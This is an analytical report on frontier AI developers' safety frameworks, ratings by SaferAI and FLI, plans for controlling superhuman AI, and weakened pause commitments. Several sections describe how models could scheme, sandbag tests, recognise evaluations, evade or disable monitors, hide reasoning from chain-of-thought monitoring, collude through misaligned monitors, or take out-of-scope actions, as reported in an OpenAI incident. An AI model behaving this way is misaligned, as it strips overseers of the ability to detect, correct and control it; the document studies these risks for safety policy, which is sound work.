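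OpenAI did best on safeguards against misuse, with 75% for saying what the safeguards should achieve. It distinguishes between resisting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), monitoring for harmful use, and limiting access to trusted users. However, no developer got more than 10% for setting a measurable target for these safeguards. Stelling and colleagues suggest, for example, a jailbreak success rate below 1%. The equivalent in the invented example above was a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

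A developer should then show that its pairs of thresholds keep the remaining risk below its tolerance. Google DeepMind got the highest score, 50%, for explaining why each level of capability calls for a certain level of security. But it scored only 4% on risk tolerance, so it had barely defined a limit to compare the remaining risk against. Stelling and colleagues average the scores for each step as if the steps were independent. A developer can therefore get credit for later steps when the first one is missing, which may make its risk analysis score too high.

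No company scored above 50% for its policies on pausing, the last step, mostly because the promises were incomplete or hedged. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each scored 50%.

### Measures against loss of control

Assurance processes scored lowest among the safeguards. The median was 6%, compared with about 28% for containment measures and 25% for deployment measures. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, while xAI, Naver and Cohere got 0%.

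To get full marks, a developer would have to state the level of capability at which it will need these processes, explain why it expects to have them by then, and set technical milestones along the way. No developer got more than 25% for its plan. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to develop "an affirmative case" that its models were safe but did not explain how. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" to its most worrying level of misalignment.

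Developers also get marks for evidence that the processes are good enough. OpenAI got 50% for listing what the processes should establish, such as that a model can't carry out tasks autonomously, but the list has no test with a pass mark. Every other developer got 10% or less.

The remaining marks are for stating assumptions. A developer might rely on a model's written reasoning to catch it scheming, which works only if that reasoning reflects what the model is doing. It might also assume that the model isn't deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Stelling and colleagues want developers to list such assumptions and test them. Google DeepMind got 50% for recognising that its approach depends on assumptions, for example about how inclined a model is to misbehave, though it did not state them for particular processes.

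The frameworks give equally little detail on how much of this risk a developer would accept. Google DeepMind has thresholds for misalignment, but it calls them "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and does not tie them to a limit on acceptable risk. Cohere leaves out autonomy and self-replication because, it says, the research on them is immature and often lacks a clear theory of how harm would occur.

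A numerical tolerance would be harder to apply to loss of control than to the example of a biological attack, because there are no attackers to count. Modellers would instead need the probability that a model tries to escape human control and the probability that the developer fails to notice in time. Both would be hard to measure through testing, since the model might behave well because it recognises the test.

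Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish a lot of research on the problem despite their low scores, and FLI's index counts it in their favour. Stelling and colleagues credit research only if the developer's framework commits the developer to using it. They considered crediting other published research but decided against it, partly because a developer may have since dropped a published experiment.

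### The peer ceiling

Stelling and colleagues also calculated the score a developer would get if it matched the highest score any developer got on each criterion, using the usual weights. They call this the peer ceiling. It is 54% overall, three times the median of 18%. It is 75% for governance, 54% for risk treatment, 47% for risk identification and 39% for risk analysis and evaluation.

In their discussion and conclusion, however, the researchers give the overall ceiling as 51%, and in the discussion they give the ceiling for risk analysis as 28%. The 28% can't be right. OpenAI alone scored 28% on risk analysis, so the ceiling must be higher if another developer beat OpenAI on any criterion in that part. Meta beat it on describing a tolerance, and Google DeepMind beat it on security thresholds. The appendix lists 39% as the ceiling and 28% as the best score of any single developer, so someone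 seems to have copied the wrong figure.

The individual scores in the appendix confirm the 39%. The error also explains the lower overall figure, because 47, 28, 54 and 75 average 51. Replacing 28 with 39 raises the average to about 54. The discussion also lists G42's governance score as 42%, while the tables list 38%, so the tables are more reliable.

With the correction, the median developer's score of 17% on risk analysis is 22 points below the ceiling, twice the 11-point gap given in the discussion. This weakens the researchers' suggestion that developers have little left to copy from one another in risk analysis and may need methods that don't exist yet.

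Their suggestion holds up better for risk tolerance alone. A developer that combined Meta's list of outcomes with the best wording from other developers would reach the ceiling of 23%, about one point above Meta's score. Nearly all the possible gain from copying is in the thresholds, where the ceiling is 48% and the highest score is OpenAI's 34%.

Some of the best wording comes from smaller or less advanced developers. Companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have the highest score on 24 of the 65 criteria. Naver, for example, got 90% for promising to repeat its evaluations every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. A developer with less dangerous models can make such promises more easily, though, because it is less likely to have to act on them soon. No developer has adopted all the best practices, so nobody has shown that one company could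 keep every promise counted in the 54%.

### Earlier ratings and later policies

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, when it labelled some leading developers "very weak". In the 2025 round, no developer was rated above "weak". Anthropic led with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%. The study of twelve frameworks gave all five developers scores within two points of these.

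Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower in 2025 than in 2024, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind. The lower scores may partly reflect a change in SaferAI's method rather than a decline in safety practices. In 2024, SaferAI considered all of a developer's public documents, including research papers and model cards. It then began assessing only frameworks, which probably hurt developers that publish a lot of research. Campos said Google DeepMind scored low despite some good safety research because it made few firm commitments.

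xAI's drop on risk tolerance, from 57% on FLI's July 2025 sheet to 13% in the study, is harder to explain. Stelling and colleagues list the changes that lowered xAI's scores between the February and August 2025 versions of its framework: a weaker commitment to outside testing, and more use of "may" in place of "would". Neither affected its marks on risk tolerance. The fall could therefore reflect stricter scoring as much as weaker wording.

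Anthropic's 34% is out of date for a different reason. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. In February 2026, after the assessment had closed, Anthropic released version 3, which dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. That promise helped it get 50% for its pause policy, but this criterion counts for about 3% of the overall score. A zero on it would lower Anthropic's overall score by less than two points, leaving it within a point of OpenAI's.

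## What developers have published about controlling superhuman systems

Developers have published most of their thinking about superhuman AI outside their safety frameworks, in research papers, essays and lists of goals. SaferAI's researchers gave these documents almost no credit. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) showed them to its panel, but noted whether each was a strategy declared by the company's leaders or a proposal from its safety researchers. The difference matters because a company can ignore its researchers' proposals without breaking a promise.

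### Google DeepMind's research agenda

Google DeepMind published the most detailed technical plan in April 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) spends more than 100 pages on how to stop AI from causing harm on a scale that affects humanity as a whole. The paper presents this as the company's approach, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg is one of its thirty authors. But it also calls the approach exploratory, a research agenda with many open problems. That may be why FLI could read it and still find no explicit strategy for controlling AGI.

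The plan covers AI that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. They see no reason why progress should stop at human level, but they leave the new risks of superintelligence to later work. Because time may be short, they prefer methods that fit into current training over ones with stronger theoretical guarantees that might not be ready in time.

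They describe four areas of risk:

- Misuse: a user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm, for example by helping to attack a power grid.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend, for example by giving an answer that it knows is wrong but that human checkers will accept.
- Mistakes: the AI causes harm without realising it, for example by overloading a power line that it didn't know needed maintenance.
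- Structural risks: harm comes from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and no single one of them is at fault.

The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most severe mistakes, and they think structural risks often call for new norms or institutions that one developer can't create. Google DeepMind already applies the misuse part of the plan through its safety framework, and it tests its safeguards by attacking them.

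There are two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that pursues the goals its developer intends. This gets harder once the model is more capable than the people judging its work, because they may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Shah and colleagues therefore propose using AI to help the judges, which they call amplified oversight. For example, two copies of a model might criticise each other's answers in front of a human judge. If one copy includes a subtle error, the other has an incentive to point it out. The developer then trains the model on the judge's verdicts and searches for unusual situations in which it might still behave badly.

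The second line of defense is for when the first has failed. The developer treats the model like an employee who might be a spy. It limits what the model can access, logs what it does and monitors its output. A monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable one.

A developer would then combine the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system's risk is acceptable. Shah and colleagues describe four kinds for misalignment, each with a weakness:

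- Inability: the model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. This suited the models of early 2025, but they warned that it might soon stop applying.
- Supervision: the developer would notice a harmful action and stop it in time. This fails if the AI monitors are misaligned too and cover for the model.
- Incentives: the training process rewarded the intended goal, so the model should have learned that goal. It is unclear how to show that training covered enough of the situations the model will meet.
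- Understanding: the developer understands the model's workings well enough to certify that it is safe. They say that the field is far from being able to do this.

The easiest of these arguments to make is inability, which runs out just as models become dangerous enough to need one.

The paper also gives no figure for how much harm would be too much. Shah and colleagues write that where to draw the line for severe harm "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" and that society should draw it. They have a point, since nobody authorized the company to choose how much risk everyone else should bear. But society has not drawn the line either, so in practice Google DeepMind decides whenever it releases a model.

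In April 2026 the company moved part of this agenda into its official policy. According to FLI, version 3.1 of its safety framework has a threshold for stealth and situational awareness, abilities that could help a model evade oversight. Once a model reaches the threshold, the company's risk assessment will cover high-risk internal uses. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

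### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023), which FLI summarises, considers optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic futures, depending on how hard alignment turns out to be, and lists six areas of research. In "Putting up Bumpers" (2025), Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman proposed a more practical approach, which was to test models continuously and use overlapping safety mechanisms so that one might catch what another misses.

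Since February 2026 Anthropic has had something closer to a work plan. Its new policy calls for a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and for regular Risk Reports. Anthropic kept both in version 3.4. As of 5 May 2026, Anthropic listed these goals in the roadmap:

| Goal | Target date |
|---|---|
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks across the industry | 1 July 2026 |
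| Advance two ambitious security research projects | 15 and 30 September 2026 |
| Check training data and model behaviour systematically against Claude's constitution, its statement of how its models should behave | 1 October 2026 |
| Find weaknesses in its misuse safeguards better than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme do | 1 January 2027 |
| Investigate some cyberattacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 |
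| Record all critical AI development work centrally and have AI search the records for signs of trouble | 1 January 2027 |
| Complete most of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 |

Two of Anthropic's seven goals bear most directly on loss of control. In the goal for October 2026, the company plans to build deliberately misaligned models and see whether its assessment methods detect them. This is a good test because the company knows in advance what the methods should detect. The other goal, for central records, would help the company notice both people and AI systems tampering with its work. But none of the seven goals is a method for aligning a model that is more capable than the people overseeing it.

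Anthropic's goals aren't binding. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, quotes the company as saying they are "no hard commitments", but that missing them would reflect poorly on it. By May, Anthropic had moved one security deadline from 15 May to 30 September to free up people for other security work, and had decided not to set a new goal on data retention. It announced and explained both changes, so outsiders can at least judge them.

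The dates are more worrying. Anthropic thinks it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its AI could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, including teams that develop AI. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its list of those goals leaves out the broadest security goal, which isn't due until July 2027. The AI could therefore have this ability several months before that goal is met.

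In its first Risk Report under the new policy, Anthropic assessed how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, given their abilities and its safeguards. It plans to publish a new report every three to six months. In the roadmap, Anthropic says the report found that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by its own models is "very low (though not negligible)", but gives no number.

Outsiders have some chance to check these judgments. Since version 3.2 of the policy, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, request an external review of a Risk Report. Such reviews may become more important because, as FLI points out, Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI will do much of the research behind future risk assessments. An AI that was hiding a danger could then help write the report on it.

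### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI describes its general approach in "How we think about safety and alignment". According to FLI's summary, the company now expects continuous progress towards AGI rather than a single transformative moment. The document lists five principles: embracing uncertainty, defence in depth (several layers of safeguards), methods that scale, human control and community effort.

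OpenAI has been more specific about monitoring. According to FLI, its framework gives four examples of safeguards against a misaligned model. An AI monitor could watch the model's actions, a person could have to approve them, people could read its reasoning, and a log that nobody can edit could record everything. OpenAI already uses a powerful reasoning model to monitor its internal coding agents. The monitor reads their full conversations, including their private reasoning, and alerts the company to actions that may go against a user's intent or break the company's security rules.

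OpenAI published a broader plan, *Built for broad benefit* (listed by FLI as "Built to Benefit Everyone"), on 8 June 2026, five days after FLI stopped collecting evidence. Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote it as the company's chief executive and chief scientist, so it is almost certainly company policy. Their first goal is to build an automated AI researcher. They believe that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, and that people will need this help to make enough progress on alignment.

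This plan is partly circular, because OpenAI would have to rely on the automated researcher before it had solved the problem of making such systems reliable. It could still work, since people can often check a proof or an experiment that they couldn't have devised, and a fairly weak model might speed up the work. But Altman and Pachocki don't explain how OpenAI would check the researcher's work, or what evidence would justify building a more capable one. Shah and colleagues would also use automation to speed up alignment research, but they don't make it the main aim.

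Three months later, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) was much franker about the state of the research. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but progress on alignment might still not stay ahead of progress in general intelligence. Pachocki wants developers to build safety cases for successively more capable systems, and wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce shared minimum standards. I think the essay is a better diagnosis than the June plan, but OpenAI still has to work out what a sufficient safety case would contain.

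In November OpenAI began calling for limits on AI itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Pachocki had proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared metric. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

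This proposal deals directly with superhuman AI, which Shah and colleagues mostly set aside. It also resembles SaferAI's pairs of thresholds, one for a model's danger and one for its safeguards. A model's perplexity could at best provide a rough threshold for danger, because a model that predicts text well isn't necessarily dangerous or hard to control. Developers would still have to agree on how to measure whether the safeguards work.

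### Meta's tests for loss of control

Meta's plan is official policy, overseen by its Chief AI Officer. In April 2026 Meta announced that its new framework had "a new section to evaluate risks around loss of control". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* counts a case as loss of control only if people can't feasibly regain control and the AI system could significantly affect the world.

Meta asks which controls would have to fail before such a situation could end in disaster, rather than trying to list the many ways it could happen. It concentrates on two controls. One is its ability to evaluate a model before deployment, which it could lose if AI development advanced faster than its testing, or if models behaved differently in tests than in real use. The other is its ability to monitor a model in operation, which it could lose if the model disabled its monitors or learned to evade them.

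Meta tests for these dangers in two stages. It first checks a model for some basic abilities: consistently completing software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours, deliberately changing its score on a test when prompted to, and pursuing a second, conflicting task alongside its main one without doing much worse at either.

A model that passes any of these checks goes on to harder tests. Meta then looks at whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer at the company, or recognise a test and behave well only while the test lasts. It also looks at whether the model can identify its monitors and get around them unnoticed. Meta counts a model as having these last abilities unless the company can rule them out with reasonable confidence. This rule is sensible because a model that hides its abilities well would produce little evidence of them.

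Meta's illustrative criteria for accepting a model's risk include a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment. If the Agent Misalignment score measures how often the model misbehaves, as the name suggests, a model could misbehave in half the test cases and still meet that criterion.

The plan has much less detail on what to do about a dangerous model. In the near term, Meta intends to improve detection, keep its models monitorable, prepare safety cases and track how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures would help Meta notice a problem, but they wouldn't make a model safer or help people regain control. Meta also leaves some of the best-known dangers for later because it considers the tests for them too immature. These dangers include a model copying its own weights to outside computers, a model acquiring money or computing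 power, and people becoming so dependent on AI that they can no longer supervise it.

FLI's panel had this framework as evidence and still gave Meta an F. The grade is defensible if a strategy must include a way to keep control, but a reviewer could also have counted the tests as the start of a strategy and given a D.

### The other five developers

xAI promises in its August 2025 framework to shut down a system fully until it has a more targeted response. FLI found no strategy for existential safety in the framework, and no sign of further work since. It found no public strategy at all from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, whose leaders have consistently played down such risks.

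Z.ai has not published its internal strategy and told FLI that many uncertainties remain about possible solutions, but it did share some of its practices. It keeps logs of internal model use for at least 30 days, searches them for abnormal activity, and edits or regenerates suspicious outputs as they appear. It also agrees with OpenAI that developers should be careful not to train models in ways that teach them to hide their reasoning. If its survey answers are accurate, Z.ai does more to control its models than its public documents suggest.

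Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral also publish the weights of many of their models, which limits what a control plan could do. Once other people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't monitor those copies or switch them off, as it can with a model on its own servers. It would have to rely much more on training and on testing before release.

### What a quantitative safety plan would bound

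FLI's staff found no quantitative safety plan at any of the nine companies. Such a plan would set upper limits on the probability of an alignment failure, in which a model attempts something harmful against its developer's intentions, and the probability of a control failure, in which nobody stops the attempt in time.

Suppose a developer's AI agents carry out 10 million tasks a year (the numbers are again invented). The developer has evidence that they attempt serious sabotage in at most 1 in 1 million tasks, and that its safeguards miss at most 1 in 100 attempts. It should then expect at most 10 attempts a year and at most one success every ten years. If it would accept only one success every thousand years, it would need safeguards that miss at most 1 in 10,000 attempts, or agents that attempt sabotage a hundred times less often.

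The limit on control failures is the easier one to support with evidence. Shah and colleagues describe a control evaluation, in which testers prompt or retrain a model to cause harm and see whether the safeguards stop it. If the safeguards caught every one of 300 independent attempts, the developer could be 95% confident that they miss no more than about 1 in 100 attempts of that kind. A model might still use a method that the testers didn't anticipate.

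For alignment, the developer would need about 3 million test tasks with no attempts at sabotage. That result would be worthless if the model could recognise the tests and behaved well only during them. The developer also cannot safely multiply the two numbers if the same flaw affects both. For example, if its AI monitors shared the agents' hidden goals, they might let every attempt through, and the developer should expect up to 10 successful attempts a year.

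Developers have published some numbers, but none that estimate the chance of losing control. Meta's model scored 40% on an honesty test, and nobody knows what chance of losing control that corresponds to. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for misuse. Testers can measure how hard it is to access a dangerous ability, but relating that to overall risk requires more research. Pachocki says the field has no satisfactory theory of how models apply what they learn in training to new situations, and probably won't have one soon without help from more powerful AI.

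Developers therefore cannot yet give a precise limit on alignment failures, but they could still publish a rough range, even one as wide as 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 a year, and explain how they estimated it.

### How well the reviewers' objections hold up

FLI's reviewers also object to the methods. The remark that "detection is not prevention" was aimed at interpretability as a main safety strategy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closest to endorsing that strategy in a 2025 essay, which FLI summarises as aiming for tools that "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. But none of the leading developers' current plans depends mainly on interpretability. In the roadmap, Anthropic treats it as one input to its alignment assessments. Shah and colleagues think it is too immature for their intended uses. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from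 trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks to more modest, practical aims.

The objection is stronger against monitoring, which all of these developers rely on. Monitoring prevents harm only if someone can act before the harm happens. OpenAI's monitor alerts the company to suspicious actions by its coding agents, but an alert could come too late if an agent had already copied a secret file. Requiring a person to approve each risky action would be safer, but it would slow the agents down and take a lot of staff time. A developer could answer the reviewer by publishing both the share of test attacks that its safeguards detect and the share they stop before any damage.

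Bowman's overlapping mechanisms partly address the same reviewer's complaint that interpretability would catch only most problems. Three checks that each miss 1 in 10 problems would together miss only 1 in 1,000 if they fail independently. But if all three depend on reading the model's reasoning, a model that keeps its plans out of that reasoning could pass all of them. The reviewer also complains that interpretability ignores the setting in which people use a model. That complaint doesn't apply to Google DeepMind's plan as a whole, because its second line of defence restricts what a model can do in that setting.

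Pachocki's distinction between goal alignment and value alignment helps answer the objection that alignment isn't enough as a main strategy. Goal alignment means that a model tries to do what someone asks of it, and value alignment means that it holds to good principles even under conflicting instructions or in unfamiliar situations. The reviewer's examples, such as chatbots that reinforce users' delusions, are mostly models that have goal alignment but too little value alignment.

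Value alignment isn't reliable yet either. Pachocki describes an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people, but took other out-of-scope actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. Pachocki also warns that a model trained hard enough on difficult goals can learn to compromise its principles to reach them. The reviewer is therefore right that developers need other safeguards too, but Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all say so themselves.

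To keep chain-of-thought monitoring reliable, OpenAI tries not to train the model's reasoning at all, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. A reviewer who called the monitoring an untrustworthy "post-hoc fine-tuning method" was therefore partly mistaken about how it works. OpenAI hasn't fully avoided training the reasoning, since it told FLI that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models. It has since fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor.

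But the reviewer's distrust looks increasingly justified. Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's primary bet for checking alignment, and reports that the company can rely on it less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing their reasoning down. OpenAI is looking for ways to repair the method and combine it with monitors that read a model's internal activity, but it doesn't claim to have a replacement.

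When critics ask for a finished plan, developers reply that they have to revise their plans as evidence comes in. Shah and colleagues expect their approach to evolve, Meta promises to review its framework at least once a year, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), identifies flexibility as the basic design principle of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's history supports this argument. In mid-2023 it had just seen its first convincing results with reasoning models, so a detailed plan from that year could hardly have included the monitoring method it later relied on most.

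Developers may not have much time for revision, though. Shah and colleagues assume that AI won't make large sudden jumps in ability without a matching increase in computing power or research effort, but they don't assume that progress will be slow in calendar time. They warn that if AI takes over AI research, people could have very little time to notice a problem and react. Pachocki strongly expects that the current pace could continue into AI that improves itself, and Anthropic thinks largely automated research could come as soon as early 2027.

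A developer that is unsure which methods will work can still decide in advance how it would respond to bad news. It could name the test results that would count as a serious warning, who would have to act on them, and what would happen to the model in the meantime. Researchers running a drug trial expect to learn as they go, but they still write down beforehand which results would make them stop.

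## Promises to pause development and how their wording has changed

A pause commitment is a developer's promise to stop developing or deploying a model that reaches a stated danger point before adequate safeguards are ready. It is the part of a safety framework where a risk tolerance would take effect. A developer gives up little by setting a limit on risk until it has to pause, when it loses time, customers and possibly its place in the market.

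In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause development. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". FLI attributes the details about the other three companies to a single reviewer, so the companies' own wording is better evidence of what changed.

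### Anthropic's wording from 2023 to 2026

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. It would test a model every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts better training methods. The tests were meant to trigger a warning when the model had about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous, so that training wouldn't pass that point between tests.

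Anthropic promised that if a test indicated danger before the safeguards were ready, it would stop training and check whether the result was a false positive. If the danger was real, it would resume training only after defining the next safety level and putting that level's containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the danger threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and senior staff would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

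Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments before loosening its restrictions.

In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic restated its promise "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But it also introduced a much broader exception, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. The earlier exception had required a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe. The broader one was still there in version 2.2, from May 2025. In the main text, Anthropic promised to "pause training until" it had the required security. In a footnote,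 it wrote that it might lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did lower its requirements, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

By early 2026 the danger thresholds had become hard to apply. On 10 February Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

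In that version Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its remaining promises have competitor-contingent conditions, meaning that they depend on what rival developers do:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
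- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

None of these promises covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is probably when a pause would be hardest and most needed. The promises to delay also require clear or strong evidence about competitors, so neither applies when Anthropic is unsure. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure.

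The term "highly capable" narrows the promises further. Anthropic would meet the definition in version 3.4 only if it had a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI that had plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. A model that could help a science graduate make a known biological weapon might fall far short of that definition. For such a model, Anthropic promises to keep its current protections or improve on them, but it no longer promises to pause if they prove inadequate.

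Anthropic softened this slightly in April 2026. In version 3.1 it added that it might pause in other circumstances too, and in version 3.4 it says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Anthropic called the addition a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. Any company is free to pause, which is why the FLI reviewer counted the change from a commitment to "consideration" as a retreat.

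People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by a supporter who takes significant responsibility for the change, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause even if others didn't, and that Anthropic was to blame for this. The defence fits version 2.0 onwards better than version 1.0, which had only a narrow exception for emergencies. thezvi reported that many close observers considered the commitments broken, and that some now saw safety promises from any developer as worthless. Anthropic did reserve the right to change its policy with its board's approval, but outsiders shouldn't rely much on a promise that a company can withdraw before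 it has to give anything up to keep it.

### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta

Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions of the company's policy, from May 2024 to April 2026. The first did not mention competitors' models. In version 2.0, from February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on other developers adopting similar ones. It removed that line in version 3.0, seven months later, but Williams and colleagues found that the idea remained. Google DeepMind could choose weaker security for a model if publicly available models with similar abilities had weaker security. It also argued that some safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

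*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework among those with conditions for halting both development and deployment. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reviewer, whose evidence included version 3.1, concluded that the company had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* credits the company with a higher security standard against misuse, but criticises it for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. According to FLI, it is also unclear which body inside the company could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement.

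In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would not deploy a model with "High" capability until it had "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, it would require safeguards during development too. But it added a section saying that if another developer released a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires of itself. The first version of the framework, the 2023 beta, did not mention competitors' models.

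OpenAI attached more conditions to this exception than Anthropic did to its own in 2025. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. The FLI reviewer still counted the section as a rollback. FLI's panel also objected that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews its risk assessments, so executives under commercial pressure could decide whether the conditions have been met.

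Meta used the bluntest wording. Its February 2025 framework said that if a model reached the critical risk threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". But a model met that threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If a competitor's model could enable the same attack, Meta could conclude that its own model was not critical, however dangerous it was. The promise therefore depended on competitors, but this condition was in the definition of the threshold, where a reader could easily miss it. Meta published a new framework in April 2026, and in July the FLI reviewer judged that Meta too had backslid on pausing.

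### Marginal risk

All these clauses rely on marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a model and the risk in some baseline situation. Developers often prefer marginal risk because it is easier to estimate than absolute risk, which is the total. They may not know how likely a biological attack is, but they can test whether people plan one better with a model than without it.

How risky a model looks depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021 in version 2 of its framework, and Anthropic used the world of 2023 in version 2.2 of its policy. These baselines are fixed, but one made up of competitors' current models changes whenever a competitor releases something more dangerous, so the same model can look risky in March and acceptable in June.

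In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks of at least six of thirteen developers referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft and Amazon were the least explicit. Microsoft mentioned freely downloadable models as part of its baseline, while Amazon mentioned only publicly available research and existing tools, which might include other models.

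There is a reasonable case for doing this. If anyone can already download a model that explains every step of a certain attack, a second developer that blocks the same information will annoy its legitimate users and may stop no attackers. Williams and colleagues find the argument intuitive but show how much a developer would have to know before relying on it.

To justify lowering its safeguards in response to a competitor's model, a developer would have to establish that the model is as capable as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would add little to the total risk. Developers struggle to establish how capable even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Competitors also keep some safeguards secret, so an outsider may underestimate them.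 Developers could learn more by testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

Whether the total risk would stay the same depends on the kind of harm. For misuse, it would stay the same only if attackers knew about the more dangerous model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because two models can have complementary strengths. For accidents, such as a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user, the harm grows with the number of people exposed. For loss of control, a second unsafe model adds to the risk. If each model independently has a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%.

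Small increases in risk can add up, as in this invented example. Developers A, B and C each have a model with a yearly chance of 10 in 100,000 of causing a catastrophe through loss of control. They take turns releasing new models, in that order. Each will accept a model that is riskier than its competitors' riskiest model by up to 1 in 100,000, which it considers a small increase. The table gives yearly chances in 100,000.

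| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| After one release each | 11 | 12 | 13 | 36 |
| After two releases each | 14 | 15 | 16 | 45 |
| After three releases each | 17 | 18 | 19 | 54 |

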